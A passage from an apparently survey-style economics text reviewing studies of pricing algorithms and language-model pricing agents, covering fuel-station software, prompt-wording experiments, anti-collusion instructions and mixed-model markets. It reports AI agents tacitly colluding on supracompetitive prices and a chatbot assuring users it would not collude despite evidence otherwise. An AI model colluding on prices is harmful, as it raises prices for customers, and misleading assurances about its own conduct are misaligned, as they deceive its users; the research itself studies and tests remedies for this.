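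Adoption raised the average margin between the retail and the wholesale price by about 9%. Margins did not change significantly at stations without a competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted but rose by about 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre, if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since better forecasts of demand or wholesale prices should have helped isolated stations too. However, the 38% figure is based on few markets, as only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes had two adopters by the end. The estimate also varies between versions of the paper. Assad and the same co-authors put it at 28% in an earlier version, while Clark and Ershov (2023), summarising a later one, report almost 40% for markets with two or three stations.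 The published version by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) still finds that margins rise only if all stations adopt.

The delay is consistent with programs needing time to learn to coordinate, but it is too short for the tabular agents in the simulations. After adoption, a typical station changed its price about nine times a day, or 3,300 times a year. At that rate, the 40,000 periods over which Calvano and colleagues followed their re-matched agents would take about 12 years. If the stations' programs did learn to coordinate within a year, they must have learned much faster than the simulated agents or pooled data from many stations.

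Assad and colleagues also found that stations in markets with two adopters became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price. This could be learned punishment, but a rule that matches lower prices would produce the same response, and Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in 2015. A shared software supplier is another possible explanation. Harrington (2024) notes that German stations widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that nobody outside the firms can observe whether competing stations use the same program, and they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the firms involved.

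The study therefore provides little evidence on whether learned strategies survive updates. The researchers do not know when suppliers re-trained or replaced their software. If suppliers did so during the year before margins rose, or afterwards, the high margins could mean that a strategy survived, that new versions learned it again, or that the software's design produces high prices in every version. The data also end in 2018, so for two stations that adopted the software in mid-2017, they cover only about six months after margins began to rise.

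### Breaking up pairs of programs

If high prices depend on a particular pair of programs, an authority could try to disrupt the pair by encouraging new firms to enter, making firms rotate their programs or requiring them to re-train. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that any such disruption destroys coordination between frozen programs. They limit the claim to frozen programs because they acknowledge that agents that keep learning can rebuild high prices.

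Rotation therefore works better when it happens more often. Suppose the profit index drops to 0.20 after each rotation and would then climb steadily to 0.80 over 40,000 periods. Rotating every 40,000 periods gives an average index of 0.50, and rotating every 10,000 lowers it to about 0.28. These figures assume that each new partner is unfamiliar. Agents that keep meeting the same few rivals may learn to collude with all of them. In the simulations where one firm repeatedly left and returned, average profits stayed well above the competitive level.

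If only one firm re-trains, it will probably learn to exploit its rival, and prices will fall. But if an authority orders both firms to re-train from scratch at the same time, it recreates the conditions in which Q-learning agents first learned to charge high prices. Staggered re-training is more promising, provided that each firm trains against a rival whose program stays fixed.

Re-training is also costly. Eschenbaum and colleagues warn that an agent may make significant losses for hundreds of thousands of periods before it earns more than the competitive profit. Firms would resist taking such losses repeatedly. They might train in a simulator instead, where an authority could hardly control which rival the agent practises against.

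None of these measures would help if high prices come from commitment or from a common supplier. A firm that re-trains may return to the same rule, and rotation changes little when one company supplies every program. Authorities would need to know the cause of the high prices before choosing a remedy. Clark and Ershov recommend starting with a census of the pricing software that fuel stations use.

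## Prompt wording

A firm that uses a language-model agent can change how the agent sets prices without any training, by editing its opening instructions, or prompt prefix. The agent then uses the new text when it sets its next price.

If a prompt edit changes the agent's prices, the interpretation depends on whether the edit also changed the task. When the agent is still told to maximise long-run profit in the same market, the most profitable way to price is unchanged, so a different price shows that the result depends on wording. But if the edit tells the agent to consider only the current period, for example, a different price follows the firm's new instruction and is no evidence that the original result was unstable. Published experiments include both kinds of edit, often under the single label "prompt sensitivity".

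### Two ways to ask for long-run profit

Fish and colleagues compared two prefixes in the standard test market. Both open with the same text, which makes long-run profit the agent's top priority, and both tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. They differ in a few lines:

- The profit prefix (P1 in the paper) repeats that profit is the main goal and warns against actions that undermine profitability.
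- The undercutting prefix (P2) encourages risky or aggressive options for gathering data and notes that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. It also advises the agent to settle on a strategy only when confident that no other is more profitable.

Neither prefix mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars. The researchers ran each one 21 times in December 2023 and January 2024, with GPT-4 setting the prices of both firms. They averaged the results over the last 50 of the 300 periods in each run.

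Prices ended above the Nash level under both prefixes, but they were much higher under the profit prefix, where some runs ended above the monopoly price. Total profits under that prefix were close to the monopoly level. Under the undercutting prefix, the mean price was 1.689, a price index of 0.48. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference in prices (p < 0.00001). The evidence for a difference in profits is weaker (p < 0.05), which is unsurprising because profit changes little with price near the monopoly level.

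The undercutting runs had a mean profit index of 0.55, lower than the 0.68 that two firms would reach if both charged the average price of 1.689 in every period. Prices must therefore have differed between firms, periods or runs, so the average does not show that most pairs settled at that price.

Agents know that lower prices sell more whichever prefix they are given, so the undercutting prefix doesn't cause the gap by supplying this fact. Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents with each prefix whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, and the agents answered yes in all 20 trials with each prefix. The undercutting prefix may still matter as a reminder, since an agent that confirms the fact when asked might not use it when setting a price.

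The experiment cannot show which words matter, because the prefixes differ in several ways at once. The undercutting prefix also calls for riskier exploration, and an agent that tries low prices may lead its rival to cut prices too. The two prefixes are therefore not strict paraphrases, since they share a goal but recommend somewhat different ways of pursuing it. Neither Fish and colleagues nor the replication described next compared two prompts that give the same advice in different words, so the effect of a plain paraphrase is unknown.

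### The same prefixes with another model

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, using the same prompts and market. Each prefix again had 21 runs.

| | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit prefix | Far above Nash, in some runs above monopoly | Mean above Nash; 16 of 21 runs above it |
| Undercutting prefix | Mean price 1.689, above Nash | Mean below Nash; 6 of 21 runs above it |

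The profit prefix produced higher prices with both models, and the difference was again statistically significant (p = 0.00006 for DeepSeek-V3.1). The wording affected how far GPT-4's prices rose above the Nash level, but it largely determined whether DeepSeek-V3.1's prices rose above that level at all. Someone who tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with only the undercutting prefix would probably have concluded that it prices competitively. Fish and colleagues later found supracompetitive prices with the newer GPT-5.2, but they tried only the profit prefix, so their result doesn't show how much GPT-5.2's prices depend on wording.

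Agents' reactions to each other are less consistent than the price ranking. Both papers estimate how an agent's price varies with its rival's price in the previous period. With GPT-4, when the rival's previous price was 1.00 higher, the agent's own price was about 0.10 higher under the profit prefix and 0.02 higher under the undercutting prefix. With DeepSeek-V3.1 the order was reversed, at 0.08 and 0.17. Garra points out that the DeepSeek agents settled early, leaving little movement to measure in the later periods, but the order was still reversed in earlier periods. Stronger reactions to the rival therefore cannot be the general reason the profit prefix leads to higher prices.

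### Testing the agents' notes as a cause

Fish and colleagues looked for the reason in the plans the agents wrote for themselves. The 42 GPT-4 runs produced 88,419 sentences of plans, of which 239 mentioned a price war. The researchers sorted these 239 with a model that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. By this measure, 221 were closer to "avoid a price war" than to "start a price war", and about 60% of those 221 came from runs with the profit prefix.

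That is only a correlation. Agents that already charge high prices have more to lose from a price war and might write about it for that reason. To test whether the words affect the price, the researchers developed a method that they call implantation:

1. Return a finished run to its state just before one of the periods from 2 to 13.
2. Keep the prefix and the price history, but replace one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and empty its file of insights.
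3. Have the model set the price for that period again, and compare it with the price in the original run.

This test cannot be run on a human manager, who cannot return to a past decision with a different plan in mind. The researchers tested three sentences on both agents in 12 periods of each of the 42 runs, which produced 3,024 new prices. They then did the same with four sentences about undercutting the competitor, which produced another 4,032.

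| Implanted plan | Change in price, profit prefix | Change in price, undercutting prefix | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |

The comparison with the original run has a weakness, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge, because the agent lost its insights and old plans when it received the new sentence. The undercutting sentences largely resolve this problem, since they involved the same deletions in the same runs but moved prices the other way. The gap of almost 0.08 between the two treatments must therefore come from the meaning of the sentences. In a separate test with a single seller, the agent also found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when the researchers erased its insights after every period but kept its plans.

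A sentence about price wars raised prices more under the undercutting prefix, and a sentence about undercutting lowered them more under the profit prefix. Fish and colleagues conclude that the profit prefix already inclines agents to avoid price wars, even when their plans do not mention them. The implanted sentence may also have replaced notes that already contained similar advice in other words. Implanting a neutral sentence in the same way would have helped to separate the prefix's direct effect from the effect of the notes.

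The method shows that words about price wars can raise the next price, but not how much of the gap between the two prefixes they explain. The increase of 0.039 is less than a tenth of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices, and each test covers only one price early in a run. Small changes could add up over 300 periods as the rival responds, but the researchers did not continue the altered runs. Sentences that mention price wars make up only 0.3% of the plans.

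A wider analysis partly addresses that last point. The researchers sorted all 88,419 sentences into 20 groups by meaning. Sentences about continuing to undercut the competitor were the most typical of the undercutting prefix, and those about keeping prices within a profitable range were the most typical of the profit prefix. The difference in wording thus appears in much of what the agents wrote, and explicit mentions of price wars are a small part of it.

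How often agents mention price wars is a poor predictor of their prices. Garra's DeepSeek agents wrote 1,610 sentences about price wars, nearly seven times as many as the GPT-4 agents wrote in the same number of runs, yet they charged less. Garra did not repeat the implantation test, so the causal evidence still comes from GPT-4 alone.

### One firm with each prefix

Competing firms might well use the same prompt. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI opened a store for sharing ready-made assistants in January 2024, and that it already offered several for pricing. But firms that write their own prompts will usually word them differently, so the researchers also ran the market with one firm using the profit prefix and the other using the undercutting prefix.

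Both firms still charged supracompetitive prices and earned supracompetitive profits when their prompts had different prefixes, so high prices don't require identical wording, at least with GPT-4. The firm with the profit prefix charged more than its rival, but less than it would have against a firm with the same prefix. The firm with the undercutting prefix earned more.

The experiment shows that a firm with the undercutting prefix beats its rival, but it does not show that a firm would gain by switching to that prefix. Two firms with the profit prefix both earned close to the monopoly profit, and if one of them switches, its rival's price falls too.

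### Noise and unequal products

The effect of wording could also occur only in a simple market where the same prices always produce the same sales. To test this, Fish and colleagues randomly varied the appeal of buying nothing from period to period, and added a sentence to both prefixes warning that the same price might earn different profits on different days. Over 21 runs with each prefix, prices remained supracompetitive, and the profit prefix again led to higher prices (p < 0.001).

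They also gave one firm a better product, with a quality of 2.75 instead of 2. Both firms priced above their new Nash levels under either prefix, and the firm with the better product charged more. The gap between the prefixes was in the usual direction but only marginally significant (p < 0.10), which may be because the sample was smaller, at 12 runs per prefix.

These two tests mostly change the market, so they add little evidence about wording itself. They do show that the difference between the prefixes did not depend on one set of demand conditions.

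### Auctions

The cleanest comparison of wordings comes from a different market, a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins the item and pays its own bid. Suppose two bidders both value the item at v and a coin toss decides ties. If one bids less than v, the other can profit by bidding slightly more, so competition drives both bids up to v and both profits to zero. Colluding bidders instead keep their bids low. If both bid zero, each wins half the time and earns v/2 on average.

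The two auction prefixes that Fish and colleagues wrote for GPT-4 differ in only one clause. Both name long-run profit as the top priority and invite risky or aggressive exploration. One adds that lower bids mean lower payments, and so higher profits from winning, while the other adds that higher bids make winning more likely. Both statements are true, and any bidder would know them. Each prefix had 12 runs.

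| Clause in the prefix | Average profit per bidder | Equal bids that would give this profit |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bids mean lower payments | 0.115v | 0.77v |
| Higher bids win more often | 0.006v | 0.99v |

The bids in the last column follow from the rules of the auction, assuming that both bidders bid the same amount and each wins half the time. Bidders given the clause about payments obtained about 23% of the most that collusion could yield, while those given the clause about winning obtained about 1%. Rounding bids to the cent could account for part of that 1%. When the item is worth 1.00, for example, both bidders can bid 0.99 and earn 0.005 each on average, and neither gains by raising its bid.

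A single true and obvious clause therefore determined whether the agents colluded appreciably. The task was the same here, since neither clause changes the goal, the rules or the advice about exploration. By that standard, the finding that GPT-4 agents collude in auctions is not stable under rewording.

Wording may matter more in the auction than in the pricing market because a bidder can win the item every time by raising its bid one cent. A firm that cuts its price slightly in the standard test market attracts only some of its rival's customers. A bidder that follows a reminder to compete harder therefore benefits immediately. This is a conjecture, as no experiment has varied the auction and the wording together.

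### Telling agents how much the future matters

Collusion depends on patience, so telling the agents to be impatient should lower prices if they follow the instruction. Fish and colleagues note that Feinberg and Husted (1993) found this effect among people in a laboratory market.

One test changed the goal stated in the undercutting prefix to earning profits over many periods, and added that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Prices hardly changed in 12 runs from March and April 2025.

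| | Undercutting prefix | With a preference for earlier profit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price | 1.689 | 1.685 |
| Median price | 1.663 | 1.680 |
| Mean profit (100 times the earlier scale) | 28.6 | 28.3 |

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) report a very different result in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and gave each agent a numerical discount factor. Over ten runs, pairs with a discount factor of 0.95 reached an average price of 1.80, which is 22% above the Nash price (a price index of 0.73). Ten runs with a discount factor of 0 ended at 1.47, almost exactly the Nash price.

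The two findings are compatible. A preference for earlier profit is consistent with any discount factor below 1, including 0.95, and in the standard test market a discount factor above about 0.4 is enough to sustain the monopoly price. An agent that followed the instruction of Fish and colleagues by discounting the future a little would therefore have no reason to give up a high price. An agent with a discount factor of 0 would ignore future punishment, so only the Nash price would make sense for it.

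The nearly unchanged average in Fish and colleagues' experiment is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The agents may have understood the instruction and correctly judged that it changed little, or they may have ignored it. Telling them to disregard future profits would distinguish the two explanations.

Telling agents to prefer earlier profit did change their plans, which were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars as those of agents with the plain undercutting prefix. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model write more about it, and that this offset the instruction's effect on prices. This is possible, but it requires two effects of nearly equal size. A simpler explanation is that neither the instruction nor the extra sentences about the future had much effect on prices.

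Keppo and colleagues show that agents can respond sensibly to a change of objective. They do not show that collusion among patient agents is fragile to wording, because a firm that sets the discount factor to 0 has changed the agent's objective. The discount factor of 0.95 is not a neutral default either, since a merchant who simply asks for good prices doesn't specify one. Calvano and colleagues used the same value for their Q-learning agents, and an agent quoted by Keppo and colleagues cited it as a reason to avoid a ruinous price war.

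### An objective that the agent overshoots

Keppo and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI, with five runs per condition. Its prices moved in the direction the instruction implied, but too far in both cases. Patient pairs settled at 2.31, 57% above the Nash price, and myopic pairs at 1.05, barely above the cost of 1.00.

Neither price serves the stated goal. If both firms charge 2.31, the demand formula gives each a profit of 0.239 per period. The price index is 1.86, but the profit index is only 0.14. The patient agents lose so many customers at this price that they earn little more than they would under competition.

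The myopic agents do worse, each earning about 0.02 per period at a price of 1.05, roughly a tenth of the Nash profit. An agent that cared only about the current period could earn more than three times as much by raising its price to about 1.33 while its rival stayed at 1.05.

The gap between these pairs is thus much larger than the change in objective can justify. In theory, patient firms can sustain prices between the Nash and monopoly levels, which can explain part of the gap. The rest looks as if the model treats "patient" as "charge a lot" and "myopic" as "charge very little". If so, even a modest change of emphasis might move prices a long way, but Keppo and colleagues did not test this because they kept the rest of the prompt fixed.

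### Telling agents not to collude

If wording can raise prices, a firm or a regulator might hope to lower them by instructing the agent to avoid collusion. This instruction adds a constraint to the agent's task, so a fall in prices would mean the agent had obeyed it and wouldn't be evidence that the original finding is unstable. Whether the instruction works still matters to anyone who wants to prevent the high prices, and three experiments have produced three different results.

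Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, without specifying how.

| Pair of GPT-5-mini agents | Average price without the instruction | Average price with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| Both myopic | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| One patient, one myopic | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| One unable to see its rival's past prices | 2.09 | 1.44 |

In three of the four pairings, the price fell to just above cost or stayed there. Only the pair with unequal information ended near the Nash price of 1.47. Keppo and colleagues call the instruction remarkably effective, and it was, at removing high prices. But a price near cost is below what a competitive firm would charge in this market. Two firms that both charge 1.04 give up about nine-tenths of their Nash profit, so few would voluntarily keep the instruction in their prompts. Myopic pairs also priced near cost without the instruction,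 so such prices are not a specific reaction to words about collusion.

Garra tried a warning instead of a prohibition, telling DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that persistently supracompetitive prices might lead to intervention or penalties. Nobody was actually monitoring, and profits were calculated as before. With the profit prefix, the mean price index was 0.24 over seven runs with the warning, compared with 0.57 over seven runs without it. Prices still exceeded the Nash level in six of the seven runs with the warning.

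With the undercutting prefix, the warning made little difference. The mean price was 1.40 without it and 1.45 with it, both below the Nash price. Garra notes that the gap between the two prefixes was no longer statistically significant under the warning. However, the mean indices still differed by 0.29, and a difference of that size can easily fail to reach significance with seven runs per prefix, so the result is not good evidence that the gap had closed.

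The third experiment, reported in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), found that a written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement. The agents acted as firms in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much of each product to supply and the total supply determines the prices. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in a different product. The researchers gave some agents a fixed "constitution" that prohibited collusion and compared them with agents that had no such text, running each condition 90 times across six pairings of models. They conclude that a declared prohibition does not bind agents under pressure to optimise.

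That conclusion is hard to accept as a general rule, because GPT-5-mini followed a much vaguer instruction to the point of giving away its profits. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

The most obvious difference between the two studies is the models they tested. GPT-5-mini had already responded to the discount factor far more strongly than DeepSeek-R1, so it may be unusually responsive to instructions of any kind. Keppo and colleagues did not report the anti-collusion test for DeepSeek-R1, and their result is based on five runs per pairing. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues pooled several models, and an average can hide one that follows the instruction.

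The markets also differ in how easily an agent can tell what the prohibition requires. An agent that sets one price can simply lower it to avoid the appearance of collusion. An agent that supplies several products may concentrate on one because that looks like ordinary good business, and it may not see the prohibition as relevant. This explanation would also fit GPT-5-mini's near-cost prices, since an agent that avoids the appearance of collusion has no reason to stop lowering its price at the Nash level.

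Finally, the three experiments used different texts and measured different outcomes. Keppo and colleagues forbade collusion, while Garra described a possible penalty, which a profit-maximising agent would weigh against the gain from a high price. Both measured prices, whereas Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded collusion in tiers based on how firms divided the market, so a modest change in quantities might not change the tier. No study has given the same prohibition to the same model in both kinds of market, so we can't say which of these differences matters most.

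Changing the consequences of collusion reduced it more than wording alone in both studies that tried it. Garra deducted expected damages from the profits of firms that kept their prices above the Nash level, without telling the agents about the rule. With the profit prefix, the mean price index over seven runs was 0.08, compared with 0.24 under the written warning. In the quantity market, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set up a system of public rules, with a program that checked for signs of coordination and applied sanctions. The share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%.

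A firm that wants to act lawfully cannot rely on the model's own assurances either. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set their prices would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it said no. That answer came from GPT-4, an earlier version of which had charged close to monopoly prices in response to a reminder to protect profitability.

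## New model versions and mixed pairs

A firm's pricing agent can change even if its prompt doesn't, because the supplier of the language model may replace it with a newer version. If every firm in a market uses that supplier, their agents all change together. If only one does, its new model competes with a rival that still runs on a different model. High prices may survive one of these changes but not the other.

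### The same prompt on a newer model

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the profit prefix they had given GPT-4 two years earlier 21 times on GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, at high reasoning effort. The mean price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, both well above the Nash price of 1.47. Mean profit, in units 100 times smaller than those used so far, was 27.19, compared with 22.29 at the Nash price and 33.75 at the monopoly price.

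These figures give a price index of 0.70 but a profit index of only 0.43. The profit index would have been 0.89 if both firms had always charged 1.79, so prices must have varied a good deal, as they did in GPT-4's undercutting runs. The mean price is higher than the median, perhaps because a few runs ended at very high prices.

The tendency to price above the competitive level thus recurs in a far more capable model, but it is weaker. GPT-4 firms with this prefix earned close to the monopoly profit, while GPT-5.2 firms obtained less than half of the possible gain. The test left out the undercutting prefix, which had pushed DeepSeek-V3.1's mean price below the Nash level.

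Other researchers have tested other developers' models. Bichler and colleagues rebuilt the same set-up with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using the profit prefix and the standard test market, and average prices came close to the monopoly level. Garra's DeepSeek runs also produced supracompetitive prices, so the profit prefix has now led to such prices with models from three developers.

A newer version may also be worse at the task. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had language models choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. When the rival always produced its Nash quantity, the best plan was to do the same. GPT-4 found this plan in all three runs. Of the later versions, GPT-4o found it in two runs out of three and GPT-4 Turbo in one. Three runs per model are too few to rank the models, but they give no reason to assume that each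 version will play at least as well as the last.

### Four models, four kinds of market

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, compared models from four suppliers under identical conditions. The market has four firms instead of two, which lowers the Nash price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. Lee took the cheapest model from each supplier, turned its reasoning off or down to the minimum, and gave it a shortened profit prefix. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods, and the results come from the last 50. When all four firms used the same model, the outcomes were as follows:

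| Model used by all four firms | Mean price | Mean profit index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |

Claude firms agreed on a single price within 10 to 15 periods. Most Gemini markets also ended near the monopoly profit, but four stayed at 3.00, the price that every Gemini firm charged in the first period. At that price each firm earns less than half its Nash profit, yet the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. In half of the DeepSeek markets, prices fell to around the Nash price through a series of one-cent cuts. GPT prices never settled, and in 14 runs they drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2.

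The GPT firms earned less than competitive firms would because they charged too much, and their customers were worse off than under a cartel.

Lee concludes that collusion is "a property of the model". The evidence supports this if "model" means one version with one reasoning setting, but it does not support ranking suppliers. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.2 both come from OpenAI and had similar instructions, yet only the GPT-5.2 firms earned more than the Nash profit on average. The two experiments differ in the number of firms, the size of the model and the amount of reasoning, so any of these could explain the difference in profits.

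### When one firm is less patient or less informed

When only one firm upgrades its model, the two firms' agents become a mixed pair. These agents may differ in several ways at once, so Keppo and colleagues tested one difference at a time. They ran each pairing of DeepSeek-R1 agents ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. The average prices in the table are calculated from the percentages.

| Pair | Price above Nash | Average price |
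|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents, same model and data | 22% | 1.80 |
| Patient agents with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 21% | 1.78 |
| One patient agent, one myopic | 10% | 1.62 |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% | 1.58 |
| Language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% | 1.59 |
| Language model and a frozen Q-learner | 2% | 1.50 |

Game theory gives a reason to expect that differences in patience and information matter. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain outcomes better for all of them than the competitive one. If any cut from the monopoly price would be followed by the Nash price forever, a firm has no reason to cut as long as its discount factor is at least

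(profit from cutting − monopoly profit) / (profit from cutting − Nash profit)

In the standard test market this is (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223), the threshold of about 0.4 given earlier. Each firm has to meet the condition separately, and a myopic firm, with a discount factor of 0, never does. It will undercut its rival no matter what the rival threatens, and a patient rival that understands this has no reason to keep its price high for the sake of future cooperation.

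Strictly applied, this reasoning implies that a patient agent and a myopic one would charge the Nash price, so it does not explain why prices stayed 10% higher. The patient agent may simply have kept its price up. If it charges 1.68, its rival earns the most in a single period by charging about 1.56, and the average is 1.62, the level Keppo and colleagues found. The patient firm would earn about 0.237 and the myopic one 0.313, both more than the Nash profit of 0.223. This would involve no threat, as with the committed pricing program described earlier. The average price alone cannot confirm this explanation.

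Information matters in the theory because a firm can only punish a cut that it notices. If the rival notices each cut with probability ρ, cutting is unprofitable when

profit from cutting − monopoly profit ≤ ρ × δ/(1 − δ) × (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

Full monitoring (ρ = 1) gives the earlier threshold of about 0.4. The discount factor must be at least 0.56 if the rival notices half of all price cuts, and at least 0.87 if it notices one in ten. The experimental result is in the predicted direction, but the fall is surprisingly large. With a discount factor of 0.95, noticing one cut in thirty would be enough to sustain collusion, and an agent that cannot see its rival's price can also infer a large cut from its own sales.

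A simpler explanation is that an agent reasons less about its rival when it can't see the rival's prices. Experiments by Bichler and colleagues suggest this. Hiding the rival's price from both Gemini agents roughly halved the price index, and so did replacing the period-by-period record with a summary. When the agents saw the full record and the rival's prices, at least 96% of their notes discussed the rival's behavior, compared with at most 6% when they saw a summary and no rival prices. A firm that buys a new pricing product may change both the model and the information its agent sees, and the change in information could matter more.

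Mixed pairs of GPT-5-mini agents also charged less than pairs of patient ones, but their average prices, 2.00 with one myopic agent and 2.09 with unequal information, were still above the monopoly price of 1.925. If the two firms in a pair charged similar prices, mixing brought them closer to the price that maximizes their joint profit.

### Language models against other software

A language model and a Q-learner did not reach sustained collusion within 1,000 periods. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to incompatible signals, since a Q-learner cannot interpret a language model's attempts at cooperative pricing. But frozen Q-learners did little better when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with Q-learners from other training runs. Their price index fell to 0.134; for comparison, a price 2% above Nash gives an index of about 0.07. An unfamiliar partner may therefore be enough to explain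 the failure, whatever kind of program that partner is.

The test with a Q-learner that was still learning ran for only 1,000 periods. Such an agent usually needs hundreds of thousands, so the test shows only how the pair behaves at the beginning. That may be the relevant phase for a shop that changes its prices once a day, but the result isn't evidence that the two kinds of agent can never learn to collude.

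Bichler and colleagues tested a wider range of opponents in a more competitive market. The products are identical and cost 0.10 to make, and all customers buy from the cheapest firm as long as its price is no higher than 0.36. Competition should drive prices to between 0.10 and 0.126, the range of equilibrium prices on the study's price grid.

Their Gemini agent that reads summaries earned 71–72% of the two firms' total profit against each of four common learning algorithms, averaged over ten runs of 2,000 periods. It did so mainly by pricing just below the algorithms while they were still trying out prices above the competitive range.

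The agent that reads the full price record behaved quite differently against a simple rule that raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step otherwise. From the third period, the agent matched the rule's price exactly. Customers split between the two firms, so the rule made a sale and raised its price, and the agent followed. Both reached 0.36 in period 21 and stayed there. The same agent failed against a learning algorithm that calculates what every possible price would have earned. That algorithm stayed one or two steps below the agent's price and took 71% of the profit, until the agent gave up its high price after about 200 periods. Each result comes from a single run, but the contrast is large enough to show that a high price depends on how the opponent responds.

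Deshpande and Jacobson found the same dependence in their quantity market. In nine runs with GPT-4 controlling both firms, average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the Nash level. When GPT-4 faced a program that always chose the most profitable reply to the previous period, the price returned to the Nash level in all three runs.

The demand formula that Deshpande and Jacobson use may explain why such a rival eliminated the high price here, while a myopic rival only reduced it in the pricing game. At the Nash equilibrium of their two-firm market, each firm produces 50 units and earns 25 before investment. If one firm cuts its output to 40, its rival's best reply is to produce about 49. The market price rises by 12%, but the first firm's profit falls to 24.7 while its rival's rises to 30.6. Cutting output from the equilibrium level never raises a firm's profit against a rival that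 responds this way. In the pricing game, by contrast, a firm that raises its price leads a profit-maximising rival to raise its own, and both can gain.

The researchers also argue that the GPT-4 pairs restricted output deliberately. They point out that the agents nearly always invested close to the best amount, and that profit-maximising replies would have brought them to the Nash equilibrium within a few periods from any point in the runs. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the best investment was always the maximum allowed, which is easier to find than the best quantity, and because the replies were calculated with a profit formula that the agents never saw. GPT-4's success against the other two kinds of rival is better evidence that it could have competed.

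### Who leads and who profits

In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, the pair with one larger and one smaller model was the only mixed pair whose price was almost the same as that of two equal models. The larger model held the high price, and the smaller one followed. They took much longer to reach agreement, but once the roles were clear, the difference in size may have helped because only one firm had to choose the price. This evidence suggests that a firm upgrading to a larger model of the same family would leave prices roughly unchanged.

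Lee tested leadership between suppliers in two setups, one with two firms on one model and two on another, and one with each of the four firms on a different model. The profit columns below come from Lee, and the price averages are derived from Lee's results for single-model markets.

| Models in the market | Profit index | Average of the single-model markets | Price index | Average of the single-model markets |
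|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.56 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1.29 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 1.01 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.04 |

Lee concludes from the profit columns that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion, and that markets with Gemini become more collusive. Gemini firms open at 3.00, higher than any other model's average, then lower their prices for about 30 periods before they almost stop reacting. Claude firms open at 2.50 and follow their rivals further down. Prices therefore tend to settle higher when Gemini is present.

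The price results are less worrying for customers. Average prices were lower in every mixed market than the single-model results would suggest, although the first two differences are small. Gemini and Claude earned more together than either did alone, largely because they avoided the excessive prices at which some all-Gemini markets got stuck. The firms were better at finding the monopoly price, but the average customer of the two models paid about the same as in the single-model markets.

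None of these differences in profit is statistically significant on Lee's main test after correction for the seven comparisons. The evidence is strongest for the market with all four models, where the effect was almost identical in two batches of runs and is significant on a second test after the same correction. But this market also includes GPT, so the result does not show that more variety lowers profits. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT firms settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them, and Lee did not test a three-model market without GPT.

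The model that keeps the price up does not gain the most from it. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, it charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek firms a profit index of 0.87 and the Gemini firms 0.59. Economists know this pattern from markets with a price leader, whose rivals charge slightly less and take more of the customers. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT, but Claude came slightly ahead of DeepSeek in the market with all four.

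Leading can still be worthwhile, since the two Gemini firms have a profit index of 0.59, compared with an average of 0.24 in an all-DeepSeek market. The firms that keep DeepSeek benefit most from their rivals' switch. Lee always switched two firms at a time, so these figures do not show what one firm would gain by switching alone.

Bichler and colleagues show that the roles can easily change. In their market with identical products, they matched an agent that reads the full price record with one that reads a summary. The table gives the lowest price on offer, averaged over the last 100 periods, and the more successful agent's share of the profit. The maximum price is 0.36.

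| Model and set-up | Market price | Larger share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, summary agent names probabilities and sees rival's price | 0.36 | Summary agent, 66% |
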